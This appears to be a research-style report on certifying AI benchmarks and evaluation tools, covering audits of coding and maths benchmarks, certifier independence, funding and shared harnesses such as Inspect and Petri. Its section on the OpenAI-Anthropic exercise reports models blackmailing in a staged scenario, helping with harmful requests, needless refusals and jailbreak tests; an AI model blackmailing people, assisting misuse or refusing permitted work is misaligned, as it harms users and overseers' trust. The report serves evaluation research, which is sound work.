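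There is even less evidence about insurers. Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs the AI insurance company Armilla AI, said on joining Appia that AI systems become more insurable when assessors can judge them against credible, shared criteria. His reasoning is sound, since an underwriter who sets a premium from a test score can lose money if the score is wrong. But a supportive quote in a press release doesn't show that any insurer has asked for a certified benchmark or offered a discount for one.

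The strongest evidence of demand for correct tests is that organisations have already paid for audits and revisions of SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath. Each organisation had either built the benchmark or used it to measure models. They needed to know where the errors were, which an audit shows, and none sought a certificate. A certificate is more useful to outsiders who can't do such an audit, but they have not yet started asking which version of a benchmark a score comes from.

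### The case against certificates

In The Markup's *Everyone is judging AI by these tests* (2024), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said that many benchmarks are of low quality, but that a widely used one is hard to leave because people want to compare new models with old ones. A certificate would give AI developers another reason to keep using a poor test. Regulators might write the certified test into their rules and buyers into their contracts, and a better but uncertified test would then struggle to replace it.

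If a certifier had required at least 50 points on each of BenchRisk's five dimensions, AILuminate would have been the only one of the 26 benchmarks to pass, under criteria that one of its own makers helped to write. At 55 points, none would have passed. A scheme that weighted longevity this heavily would also favour organisations that can afford to keep test items private and run the tests themselves. McGregor's team does not want all benchmarks to follow its advice, because open data is often better for science, but a buyer who looks only for a certificate would miss that distinction.

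One reply is that benchmarks become entrenched even without certificates, and that scrutiny helps to dislodge them, as it did SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. If certificates expired, decisions to retire a benchmark would become routine, whereas they now often depend on a developer's willingness to criticise a test it has promoted. This works only if the certifier is willing to let certificates lapse. Regulators could also reduce the risk of entrenchment by specifying the properties a test must have instead of naming a particular benchmark, so that new tests could qualify on the same terms.

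Cost is the other common objection. Checking a sample of 153 coding tasks would take roughly 600 hours, or $60,000 at $100 an hour. A large AI developer could easily afford that, but it could be more than a university team has for its whole benchmark. Singapore accredits testers for free, and a public body could likewise pay for checks on the few benchmarks that affect safety decisions. Most benchmarks support research papers and don't need a certificate.

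The money would be wasted if users misunderstood what the certificate meant, as the claims around iVolution's mark suggest they might. A certifier can limit this by printing the exact finding and the approved uses on the certificate. "Fewer than 5% of these 500 tasks are defective" is harder to exaggerate than "trusted". But people advertising the certificate could still misrepresent it, so the certifier would also need the right to withdraw its name from misleading claims.

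Certification could also be premature for some kinds of test. Anka Reuel, who led BetterBench and co-wrote the BenchRisk paper, told NPR that researchers still haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that every step from a single model to a system of several agents adds new sources of variation. Certifying a test of cooperating agents might therefore lead people to trust a measurement that researchers don't yet understand. This objection is weaker for coding and mathematics benchmarks, where reviewers can show that a test rejects a correct fix or that an answer key is wrong, even if they disagree about how well the score reflects a model's wider abilities.

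## The independence, access and funding of the certifier

Both organisations behind the best-known audits of 2026 had a stake in the results. Epoch AI audited FrontierMath, which it had written with OpenAI's money, and OpenAI audited two coding benchmarks that customers use to compare its models with its rivals'. Both reported high error rates, so neither seems to have concealed faults to protect itself. But their interests may still have affected which tests they examined, when they examined them and who could check their work.

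### What the 2026 auditors could gain

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes its contract with OpenAI, which commissioned and owns the benchmark's original 300 problems. OpenAI has the statements and solutions for 250 of them and was to receive only the statements for the other 50. Epoch AI may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

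Epoch AI also needed permission to disclose who was paying. It announced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming OpenAI, and did not get permission to do so until the run-up to the launch of OpenAI's o3 model. According to Fortune (2025), o3 scored just over 25% on the benchmark, while Epoch AI had found that other leading models scored below 2%. A contractor then complained on the web forum LessWrong that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role, and Epoch AI's associate director apologised. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor, but many never heard this. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch AI's lead mathematician would not vouch for the o3 score until Epoch AI had tested the model on the 50 problems.

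Those 50 problems are a fairly weak safeguard. If a model's true ability would earn it 25%, it would have to score about 13 points higher on the other 250 problems than on the 50 before chance became an unlikely explanation, so a smaller advantage could go unnoticed. A developer that has the 50 statements could also work out the solutions itself.

When Epoch AI audited the benchmark in 2026, it reported errors in 42% of the problems, even though a low count would have protected its reputation and the value of earlier scores, including its sponsor's. It also kept the old version's results online. But only 12 of the 338 remaining problems are public, and Epoch AI states that OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark. Outsiders therefore can't check most of the corrections without the agreement of OpenAI, whose models the benchmark ranks. A third party with full access could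 have drawn a random sample of the corrected problems and reported how many were still wrong.

OpenAI had more to gain from discrediting SWE-Bench Pro, since its GPT-5.5 overtook a Claude model once Artificial Analysis replaced that test in its coding index. That interest doesn't make the audit wrong. The tasks are public, OpenAI published its method, and the engineers it brought in formed their own view before they saw the automated analysis. The best confirmation came from a team with the opposite interest. Its members were mostly from the benchmark's original maker, and they repaired or removed most of the benchmark's tasks.

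The conflict of interest is more likely to affect which benchmarks are audited. A developer has much more reason to audit a benchmark on which its models do badly than one on which they lead. Even if every finding were correct, the audits as a whole would then favour the developer. A third party could avoid this by choosing benchmarks according to how many people rely on them.

A third party might also have acted sooner. The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 randomly drawn tasks and urged readers not to switch. Many of the tests barely checked the requested feature. In one task, about an operator that should report whether a value is missing from a list, the tests expected the wrong answer because the original programmer had made a mistake and fixed it only later. A reader who audited the whole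 benchmark estimated that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable and reported this to the maintainers, but got no reply.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation four and a half months later. It had reason to be cautious about the post, which relied heavily on Claude's reading of the tasks, because nobody had measured how often Claude was wrong. However, the post's sample was random, unlike OpenAI's own, and nobody had a duty to respond to it. A certifier with a contract could have required the maker to respond.

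### What a credible certifier needs

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to hold no direct stake in the companies they assess and not to depend on any one client for a material share of their income. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that auditors of frontier AI companies could meet such a limit, since 10% requires at least ten clients and there are few such companies. A benchmark certifier would find this easier because there are many more benchmarks than leading developers.

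A certifier should not sell repairs either. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, would bar evaluators from selling advice or remediation to the companies they evaluate, as US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to their clients. A certifier that charged makers for correcting defective items would profit from finding too many defects, and would later have to judge its own corrections. (Two of the four researchers work for Humane Intelligence, which provides evaluations, so they have an interest in how such rules turn out.)

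A certifier needs access to the items, the scoring code and the logs of earlier attempts. The prompt alone would not have revealed the fault in pylint-4551. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that contracts settle rights of access, the handling of sensitive information, conflicts of interest and legal protection. It warns that a developer with too much control over evaluators' notes or records could undermine the assessment.

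Kalkar and colleagues propose that the evaluator list, before testing begins, the information it needs, with a neutral arbitrator to settle disputes. They also want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid result, so that a company can't improve its outcome by withholding files. Under this rule, a benchmark maker who refused to show the hidden tests could not get a certificate based on the prompts alone.

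**Freedom to publish.** In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access inside the companies. Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publishing the findings have already arisen. A certifier should settle its right to publish in its contract before it sees any items. The maker should be able to correct factual errors, but not to stop a report or choose its date. Certifiers also need to disclose who has applied, and a public register of submissions would let buyers tell a test that failed from one that nobody submitted. Buyers of dyes can't tell this from the labels.

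Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, told the advocacy group Fathom that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate" among evaluators, and that accreditation is the first thing to build (*Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*). Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding tests of evaluators' skill in their routine work. A certifier could do this by planting defects in the material its reviewers check. Kalkar and colleagues would also limit each approval to defined kinds of work, which would help because a team that reviews coding tasks well may know little about jailbreaks.

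Fathom points out that nobody has settled whether the evaluator, the developer or the deploying company is liable when a system passes an evaluation and later causes harm. Open-ended liability would keep certifiers out of the market, while complete immunity would give them less reason to be careful. Even a perfect reviewer who checks only a sample will sometimes pass a bad batch. It would therefore be fairer to hold a certifier liable for breaking its published procedure, for example by letting the maker choose the sample, than for every bad batch it passes.

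Certifiers of red-teaming datasets also need protection against losing access to models and against legal threats. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes research showing that people who probe models face both risks, which has led to calls for a "safe harbour". A certifier that has to send thousands of harmful requests to a commercial model should get the provider's written permission first.

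### The ISO/IEC standards

Three international standards require most of these conditions. ISO/IEC 17025 covers laboratories, which here would mean the teams that run the harness or review the items. A laboratory must identify threats to its impartiality, estimate the uncertainty of its results, and keep records that would let someone repeat the work. It must also validate any method it developed itself or uses outside its intended scope. A laboratory that cited SWE-bench Verified as a measure of general programming skill would therefore need evidence that the benchmark can support that claim.

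ISO/IEC 17043 covers organisations that run proficiency tests, in which several laboratories measure the same thing and the organiser compares their results. The organiser commonly gives each laboratory a score

z = (x − X) / σ

where x is the laboratory's result, X the agreed value and σ the spread that the organiser allows. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and one beyond 3 in either direction calls for action. Suppose that several laboratories run a frozen model with an agreed score of 70% on a 500-item benchmark, and σ is 1 percentage point. A laboratory that reports 71.5% gets 1.5 and passes. One that reports 66% gets −4 and has to find out what is wrong with its set-up. An organiser could test reviewers in the same way, by sending every team the same 60 items with 30 planted defects.

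ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products, processes and services. The certifier may not design, make or distribute what it certifies, or advise its client on it. This rule would bar Epoch AI from certifying FrontierMath and MLCommons from certifying AILuminate, because they developed those benchmarks. The people who decide on a certificate must not be those who carried out the evaluation. The certifier must also keep checking what it has certified where its scheme requires it, and have insurance or reserves to cover its liabilities. The client may pay for certification, but the certifier must explain on request how it is funded.

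National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the United States, assess organisations against these standards. The accreditation bodies themselves follow ISO/IEC 17011 and assess one another, so that one country can rely on another's accreditations. Each EU member state appoints a single accreditation body. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN told Fathom that clients' payments will always create a "perception of loss of impartiality", and that accreditors exist to make sure everyone follows the rules.

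Accreditation, though, covers a stated scope. For benchmarks, that would require a published scheme that defines a defective item and sets a sampling plan and a limit on defective items. Nobody has written such a scheme. Kalkar and colleagues argue more broadly that neither the criteria nor the institutions to accredit AI evaluators exist. Singapore's programme for AI testers is an exception, but it does not cover benchmarks.

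### Proposals for AI evaluators

The most detailed plan for AI audits has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence a reader can place in an audit's conclusions. The estimates below come from Brundage and colleagues (January 2026), who call the costs very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Typical access | What it should catch | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, limited private documents | Glaring faults and gaps | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
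| AAL-2 | At least several months | Some model internals, test logs, staff interviews | Carelessness and selective reporting of results | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Every model, system and decision | Most concealment | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Deliberate, well-resourced deception | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

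The rules on independence tighten with each level. An AAL-1 auditor only has to disclose conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, staff who move between an auditor and a company must observe a waiting period. From AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must fund the audit. Many contributors to the plan work for organisations that assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from more demand for audits.

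Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to check that evaluations measure what they are supposed to measure, but the methods they list for each level do not include checking a benchmark's items. An AAL-2 auditor who reproduces a sample of the company's own evaluations would also reproduce any errors caused by defective items. Checking a sample of a coding benchmark would cost roughly $60,000, between a tenth and a fifth as much as an AAL-1 audit, and every later audit that used the benchmark could rely on the result.

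A 2025 report by the Frontier Model Forum describes three functions of outside assessment. Confirmation checks whether the developer's own assessment was sound, robustness tests the same claims by different methods, and supplementation adds expertise or staff that the developer lacks. Certifying a benchmark would be closest to confirmation, which includes re-running tests and reviewing their design. A reviewer might ask whether a hacking exercise tests real attacks or only puzzle-solving. The Forum acknowledges that a design review can't catch errors that appear only when the test runs, so a certifier would have to re-run the tests as well as review their design. Supplementation may be useful to the developer, but it gives outsiders little assurance because the assessor is working as part of the developer's team.

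The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, dated December 2025, is a standard for the evaluators themselves. Brundage and colleagues describe it as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. It requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Brundage and colleagues also draw on it for the rules that payment must not depend on the result and that evaluators must be free to choose their methods. By contrast, the guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has sections on choosing, running and debugging evaluations but none on independence or payment. AEF-1 could serve as a model for the contract between a certifier and a benchmark's maker, although it was written for evaluations of AI systems.

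Several US states have begun to license or register evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues describe the main laws:

- California's SB 813, which passed in September 2026, lets organisations earn a state designation by showing "expertise, independence, and documented methods". It does not oblige any developer to use them.
- Illinois will require the largest developers to have an annual audit from 2028, by auditors who are financially independent of them.
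- Connecticut's pilot will approve up to five organisations, and companies that pass their checks can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases.

The FRONTIER AI Act, proposed in Congress, would require an assessment every six months by evaluators that the Commerce Department licenses. All these measures concern people who evaluate models or systems, so they would affect benchmarks only if the licensing authority treated the choice of benchmark as part of the evaluator's methods.

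Two proposals would come closer to checking the tests. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) recommends an EU body that would approve evaluators, review them periodically and audit the methods and results of evaluations, including those by developers and the EU's AI Office. The body would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of US public companies. Kalkar and colleagues want separate "validation institutions" to study whether evaluation methods work and to supply shared testing materials, a role that a benchmark certifier could fill.

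### Who should pay

Credit ratings show what can happen when the assessed party pays. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate the securities they were selling, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Kalkar and colleagues recount how securities backed by risky mortgages received the top rating and how investors who trusted the ratings lost money. Financial auditing had failed in a similar way a few years earlier. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud.

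Benchmark certification could fail in the same way without anyone lying. Suppose that 10% of a large benchmark's items are defective, and that two certifiers each check 59 random items and pass the benchmark if they find no defects. The first certifier's careful reviewers catch 80% of the defects they see, so it would pass this benchmark less than 1% of the time. The second's hurried reviewers catch 17%, so it would pass the benchmark about 36% of the time. A maker who tried three certifiers like the second would have about a 74% chance of getting at least one certificate, which would look the same as one from the first. If makers choose and pay the certifier, more of them will go to the second, because it is more likely to pass them and its reviews cost less.

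| Who pays | Existing or proposed example | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test's maker | Biological Stain Commission | Needs no new law | Strict certifiers lose clients, and poor makers stay away |
| An AI developer | Drug companies' fees for US safety reviews | Developers can afford it | The developer pays for checks on tests that suit it |
| A pooled fund | Koivula and Tlaie's AI Assessment Fund | No client picks its own certifier | Voluntary contributors can stop paying |
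| The state | Singapore's free accreditation of testers | Open to makers without money | Budgets and priorities change with governments |

Drug companies pay the Food and Drug Administration, a government agency, to review their applications. These fees are a better precedent for funding certifiers than they first appear, because a company can't take its application to a more lenient reviewer. An AI developer that hires an evaluator can usually choose a more lenient one.

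Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million, to a fund under an independent non-profit. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them so that none gets too close to one company. They want the Frontier Model Forum to bring in the first members. This would be quick, but the fund would start under the developers' own association. At $60,000 per check, $10 million would cover more than 160 benchmarks, so certifying tests would take only a small part of the fund.

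A voluntary fund can still depend on its donors. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms. The trust's separation from Meta protects the board's members, but the money was meant to last six years, and the board relies on Meta to top it up. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore make contributions compulsory and keep companies and evaluators out of the fund's management. They would also put part of the money into a protected reserve for replication and retesting, which neither the funders nor the original evaluators could veto.

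One precedent cited for funding certifiers is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The law requires companies to fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its budget. The precedent is only partial, because those fees pay for the inspectors of auditors, while US companies still choose and pay the auditors. A fund that both paid and assigned certifiers would go further than financial regulation does.

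State funding would remove the dependence on developers, but Kalkar and colleagues warn that political shifts, funding restrictions and salary caps can weaken public bodies. A public body may also have an interest in protecting tests it helped develop. NIST's centre for AI standards worked with Scale AI on the chemistry benchmark DualChem, so it could not certify that test independently. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes non-profit auditors funded jointly by companies, governments and donors, so that no single funder would be indispensable. Companies would have no seats on the board.

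For the few benchmarks that affect safety decisions, a compulsory pooled fund looks best, because it stops makers from choosing their certifier and pays for tests whose makers have no money. It would need legislation. Until then, makers will probably pay for any certification themselves, and the most useful protection would be an accreditor that rechecks some of each certifier's samples without warning. In the example above, a careful recheck of the hurried certifier's 59 items would usually find four or five defects where it had reported none.

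## Sharing evaluation tools between developers

Developers, governments and non-profits already share some of their testing tools, mainly to avoid each writing the same software. How much an outsider can check depends on what they share, because even a well-funded certifier can check only what a test's maker lets it see.

| Shared material | What another party can check | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
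| Items | Whether the prompts and answer keys are right | Models train on them |
| Scoring code | Whether it accepts valid answers and rejects invalid ones | Developers learn what the checks miss |
| Evaluation harness | Whether the software delivers prompts and adds up results correctly | Every user inherits the same bug |
| Environments, such as containers and simulated services | Whether an agent can complete the task, or find the answer lying in a file | Weak points become public |
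| Logs | What the model did, and whether another judge reaches the same verdicts | Items and dangerous replies leak with them |
| Trained judges | How often the judge is wrong on replies that people have labelled | Developers use the judge to filter replies |

### Inspect

Inspect is an open-source evaluation harness that UK AISI released in May 2024. The institute now develops it with Meridian Labs, a group founded by Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* documentation, a test has three parts: a dataset of prompts with reference answers, a solver that answers each prompt, and a scorer that grades the answers.

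One of the documentation's examples is a test of short factual questions. The dataset comes from Hugging Face, the solver sends each question to the model once, and the scorer uses a model to compare the reply with the reference answer. The user runs the test with one command that names the test and the model. In a second example, a hacking puzzle, the solver is an agent that can run commands inside a container. The agent has up to three attempts to submit a hidden string, and the scorer checks whether its answer contains that string.

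Testers who copy such examples also copy their defaults. According to the tutorial, one of the model-graded scorers uses the model under test as its own judge unless the user names another. A tester who overlooks this gets self-graded scores, and some models rate their own output more favourably.

Inspect saves a log of each run, so an outsider can check the judge model without paying to run the tested model again. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Workflow* shows how to grade one GPT-4 log with four judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. The scoring command can overwrite the original scores, so anyone who receives a log should recompute the scores or ask for a checksum made when the run ended.

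OpenAI has used shared records in a similar way. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. Few outsiders have the resources to repeat this, so OpenAI gave reviewers its test records and details of its method over several weeks. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the reviewers' comments changed the final procedure and that the company published its reasons for rejecting other recommendations. But OpenAI's contracts require outside testers to get its written approval before publishing, so a reviewer who found an embarrassing fault might not be free to describe it.

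### How Inspect Evals reviews its tests

Inspect Evals is a collection of more than 200 ready-made tests that run on Inspect. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026), Generality Labs, a London non-profit, maintains the collection. The institute launched it because organisations were each writing their own versions of the same benchmarks, with little peer review. Many of the tests are ports, in which a contributor has rewritten an existing benchmark's code for Inspect, and the rewriting can introduce new errors.

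*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how the project reviewed ported evaluations in its first eight months. Volunteers worked in five-week groups, with one manager for every five to ten engineers. The manager and a peer reviewed each volunteer's plan. Volunteers then ran one another's code on part of the data, and the project read logs to confirm that a strong model or a person could complete the items. Finally, contributors compared a leading model's score with the published one and investigated any gap of more than 5%.

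Abbas and colleagues say such gaps were "fairly common". They blame authors who don't publish their exact settings, and also mention bugs in the original code, but give no count of either. Some of the gaps were probably due to chance, because contributors often ran only 10 to 20% of a test to save money. If a model scores 70% on a 500-item test and a contributor runs a perfect port on 50 random items, the result will be more than 5 points off about 40% of the time. A faulty port that lowers the model's score by 5 points would still give a result within 5 points of 70% about half the time.

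A certifier could avoid most of this noise by feeding the same stored answers to the original scoring code and to the port. Any answer that the two grade differently reveals a discrepancy, even in a small sample. This wouldn't catch a port that words its prompts differently, but comparing the prompts directly would.

The full review became too much work as the collection grew. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains that the project stopped accepting test code on 8 May 2026. Contributors now keep the code themselves and submit a short file that points to one exact version of it. Automated checks confirm that this version exists and that the test's name is not already in use. Claude then reviews whether the code would run, whether it matches its description, and whether it does anything malicious, such as stealing passwords. Inspect Evals still refers contributors to guidelines on validity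 and scoring, but a test no longer has to meet them to be listed. A listing therefore suggests that a test runs and roughly matches its description, but it is weak evidence that the answer keys are right.

The maintainers of Inspect Evals acknowledge a trade-off between quality and ease of contribution, and are considering a minimum standard. They also handle corrections well, giving each test a version such as 3-A, as described in *Task Versioning*. The number goes up when a change may make old and new scores incomparable, and the letter when only the way of running the test changes. The port of MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, had reached 4-B by February 2026, according to Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task*.

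### Moonshot, Harbor, Petri and Codex CLI

Moonshot, an open-source toolkit from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, combines benchmarks and red-teaming. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends software such as Inspect and Moonshot because evaluators who write their own are more likely to make one-off coding errors, and because common software makes results easier for others to repeat.

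Harbor comes from the team behind Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. It gives agent tasks a common format, in which each task is a folder containing the instructions, the files that build the container and the tests used to score it. Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro are both available in this format. Meridian Labs makes an interface that lets Inspect users run Harbor tasks. Sharing tasks this way saves a lot of rewriting, but any defects in a benchmark carry over too.

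Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, generates its tests as it runs. The person running it writes a short instruction describing a situation to explore. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates any tools, and a judge model scores the conversation. An outsider can inspect the instructions and check the judge, but no two runs produce the same conversations. Because there is no fixed set of items to sample, a certificate for Petri would have to cover the procedure and the judge's error rates.

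Codex CLI, the coding agent that OpenAI suggests as a common scaffold, is also open-source. Inspect can run the same test with Codex CLI, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, so testers can compare all three if they suspect that one favours its maker's models.

### The OpenAI-Anthropic exercise

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Both relaxed some of the external filters that would have blocked the tests. They exchanged results before publishing on 27 August, to reduce the risk of misunderstandings.

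Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini alongside Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In its largest test, a version of Opus 4 without the usual refusals acted as the auditor, working from 250 starting instructions. Another copy of Opus 4 judged the conversations without being told which model had produced them. Each model's score was an average over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). OpenAI (2025) tested whether Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 followed instructions in the right order of priority, resisted jailbreaks, invented facts or behaved deceptively.

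| Test | Run by | Main result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with misuse | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help with clearly harmful requests | The scores depend on a fairly arbitrary set of instructions |
| Needless refusals | Anthropic | o3 scored high in about 4% of conversations, Sonnet 4 in under 1% | The scenarios were extreme |
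| Blackmail in a staged scenario | Anthropic | o3 did it in 9% of samples, o4-mini in 1% | Anthropic had to change the scenario for these two models |
| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly | A test that everyone passes can't rank them |
| Resisting jailbreaks | OpenAI | The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini | Judge errors explain most of the gap |
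| Avoiding invented facts | OpenAI | The Claude models refused up to 70% of questions | The models could not browse the web |

Neither company found a badly misaligned model, and both warned against exact comparisons. Their reasons show how a test can reflect its maker's habits. Anthropic had built its scaffold for Claude and gave tool instructions as plain text instead of using OpenAI's own mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of conversations, which Bowman and colleagues attribute almost entirely to this set-up. They think the set-up made the more complex results harder to interpret but hardly affected the misuse results.

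OpenAI's set-up sometimes favored Claude. In one test, people had searched for conversations that broke particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then replayed those conversations to Claude. Claude did very well, as one would expect when the attacks were designed for other models' weaknesses.

The jailbreak test applied about 20 disguises to each of 60 forbidden questions. In one case, a landlord who despised babies, old people and people with disabilities asked what to tell prospective tenants. Opus 4 replied with lawful criteria, such as income and rental history, and the judge wrongly marked this as a failure. Sonnet 4 refused outright and passed. OpenAI found that the judge made such errors with every model, but more often with the Claude models, because it had trouble with refusals that redirect the user.

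The exercise exposed faults that might have stayed hidden if each company had tested only its own models. It was not an audit of the tests, however, and neither company checked a random sample of the other's items.

OpenAI concluded that standard scaffolding would make future exercises easier. Bowman and colleagues expected joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take so much organising, and thought that openly released tests would reach more people. Two months later, Anthropic openly released Petri, which grew out of the auditor in this exercise.

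### Private tests run by a neutral party

Open release doesn't work for tests that lose their value when developers see them. Owners of private test sets each restrict access in their own way, and it is hard to get results on these sets for Inspect Evals, so Abbas and colleagues propose a trusted central protocol for them. They also want a shared database of trusted logs that records where each log came from, so that organisations don't have to pay to repeat one another's runs.

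A neutral body could extend sharing to tests that companies now use only internally. Each company would submit a test, and the body would check a sample of its items, run the test on every company's models and publish the scores. NIST's sequestered testing programme already does part of this.

Companies should not be scored on tests they supplied. If each company supplies one test, two companies' models can be fairly compared only on the tests from the other companies. That leaves one test if three companies take part and four if six do. The certification body would probably also need tests of its own.

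Developers would gain a comparison that rivals could not dismiss as favoring the developer that built the test. They would risk an outsider finding defects in their tests and rivals keeping test items sent to their servers during testing.

### The risks of common tools

**One bug reaches everyone.** Abbas and colleagues warn that a central collection can become a single point of failure and spread its errors through the field. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* for Inspect lists several faults of this kind that the maintainers corrected in October 2026:

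- Two scoring functions gave perfect marks when the reference answer became empty after the software had tidied it up for comparison.
- A blank option in a multiple-choice question could shift the letters of the other options.
- When a tester ran several Hugging Face models at once, the software could answer every request with the model and settings of the first.
- Some prompts that mixed text and images reached the model in a different order from the one their authors wrote, so scores may change when testers run them again.

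The third fault is the most serious, because a tester comparing two models could have attributed one model's answers to the other. The changelog does not show how many published scores these faults affected.

Private harnesses have bugs too, and outsiders never see them, whereas anyone can read the list of corrections to Inspect, which has had more than 240 contributors. The harder problem with shared tools is that agreement between laboratories is weaker evidence when they all use the same software. The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* reports that Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, abandoned its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, and that METR has built its testing platform on Inspect. If these groups and UK AISI get the same score, a shared bug may be the cause. The institutes of Singapore and Korea each wrote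 their own software for their joint test of data leaks, so the close agreement on most of their results was better evidence. A certifier should keep at least one independent harness to check scores from shared tools.

Switching to a common tool can also change scores. METR expanded its set of tasks when it moved to Inspect. It announced both changes and retested models, which OpenAI notes with approval. Without the new runs, readers could have mistaken score changes caused by the software for changes in the models.

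**Developers tune to the common test.** A company can train on any public test item, and it can run Petri throughout training until the judge stops flagging problems. This might make the model behave better, or only teach it to avoid what the judge flags. For ordinary benchmarks, sharing the harness and scoring code but keeping the items private avoids much of the problem. For Petri, an outside tester could write new instructions and use a different judge.

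Sharing sensitive tests risks leaking them. Harnesses, the software that runs the tests, contain few secrets, so developers can share them even if they disagree about how to handle dangerous requests. Logs are riskier because they contain both the requests and the replies. Anthropic removed details about weapons and drugs from the examples it published in 2025, which protected the public but also prevented readers from checking the judge's verdicts on those cases. A certifier would need to see the originals under a confidentiality agreement.

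The 2025 exercise gives some support to the objection that a company's tool favours its own models, though the effects did not all go in the same direction. Porting tests into neutral software would partly address this, but it takes time. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* describes moving tests into partners' frameworks as "quite painful", and gives this as a reason to want one common standard. Neutral software doesn't remove bias in the test items or the judge, so the certifier would still have to check both for each family of models.

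### Why certify a widely used tool first

A certificate for Inspect's scoring functions would be more widely useful than a certificate for one benchmark, because it would support results on many of the 200 or more tests built on Inspect, including some that nobody will pay to certify separately.

A harness is also easier to check than a benchmark. Experts can disagree about whether a coding test measures programming skill, but a blank option clearly should not shift the answer letters. A certifier could write a few thousand cases with known results, including empty reference answers, malformed replies and two models running at once, then run them automatically on each new version of the harness and publish every failure.

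The main difficulty in certifying shared tools is how quickly they change. Inspect's maintainers issued 11 versions between 6 and 31 October 2026, far too many for people to review one by one. Laboratories could agree to use one certified version for several months, but new models often require a newer version of Inspect. The certifier could instead certify only the parts that load items, score answers and add up results, which should change slowly. Each laboratory would test the connection to a new model itself by sending known prompts and checking that they arrive complete and in order.

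UK AISI and Meridian Labs could not issue the certificate because they develop Inspect, and METR would also have a conflict of interest because it contributes code to Inspect. The certifier would probably have to be an organisation that understands evaluation but uses other software, which is another reason to maintain alternatives to Inspect.

The most used ports in Inspect Evals should come next. Its users include UK AISI, NIST's centre for AI standards and METR, according to a funding page on Manifund, a charitable fundraising website. Some users run familiar benchmarks to check that they have configured a new model correctly before serious testing. A faulty port could therefore mislead them about the model's set-up as well as its score. Stored-answer checks on the ten or twenty most popular ports would cost far less than reviewing their items. The items would still need their own checks,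 because even a perfect harness would reproduce SWE-Bench Pro's defective scores.
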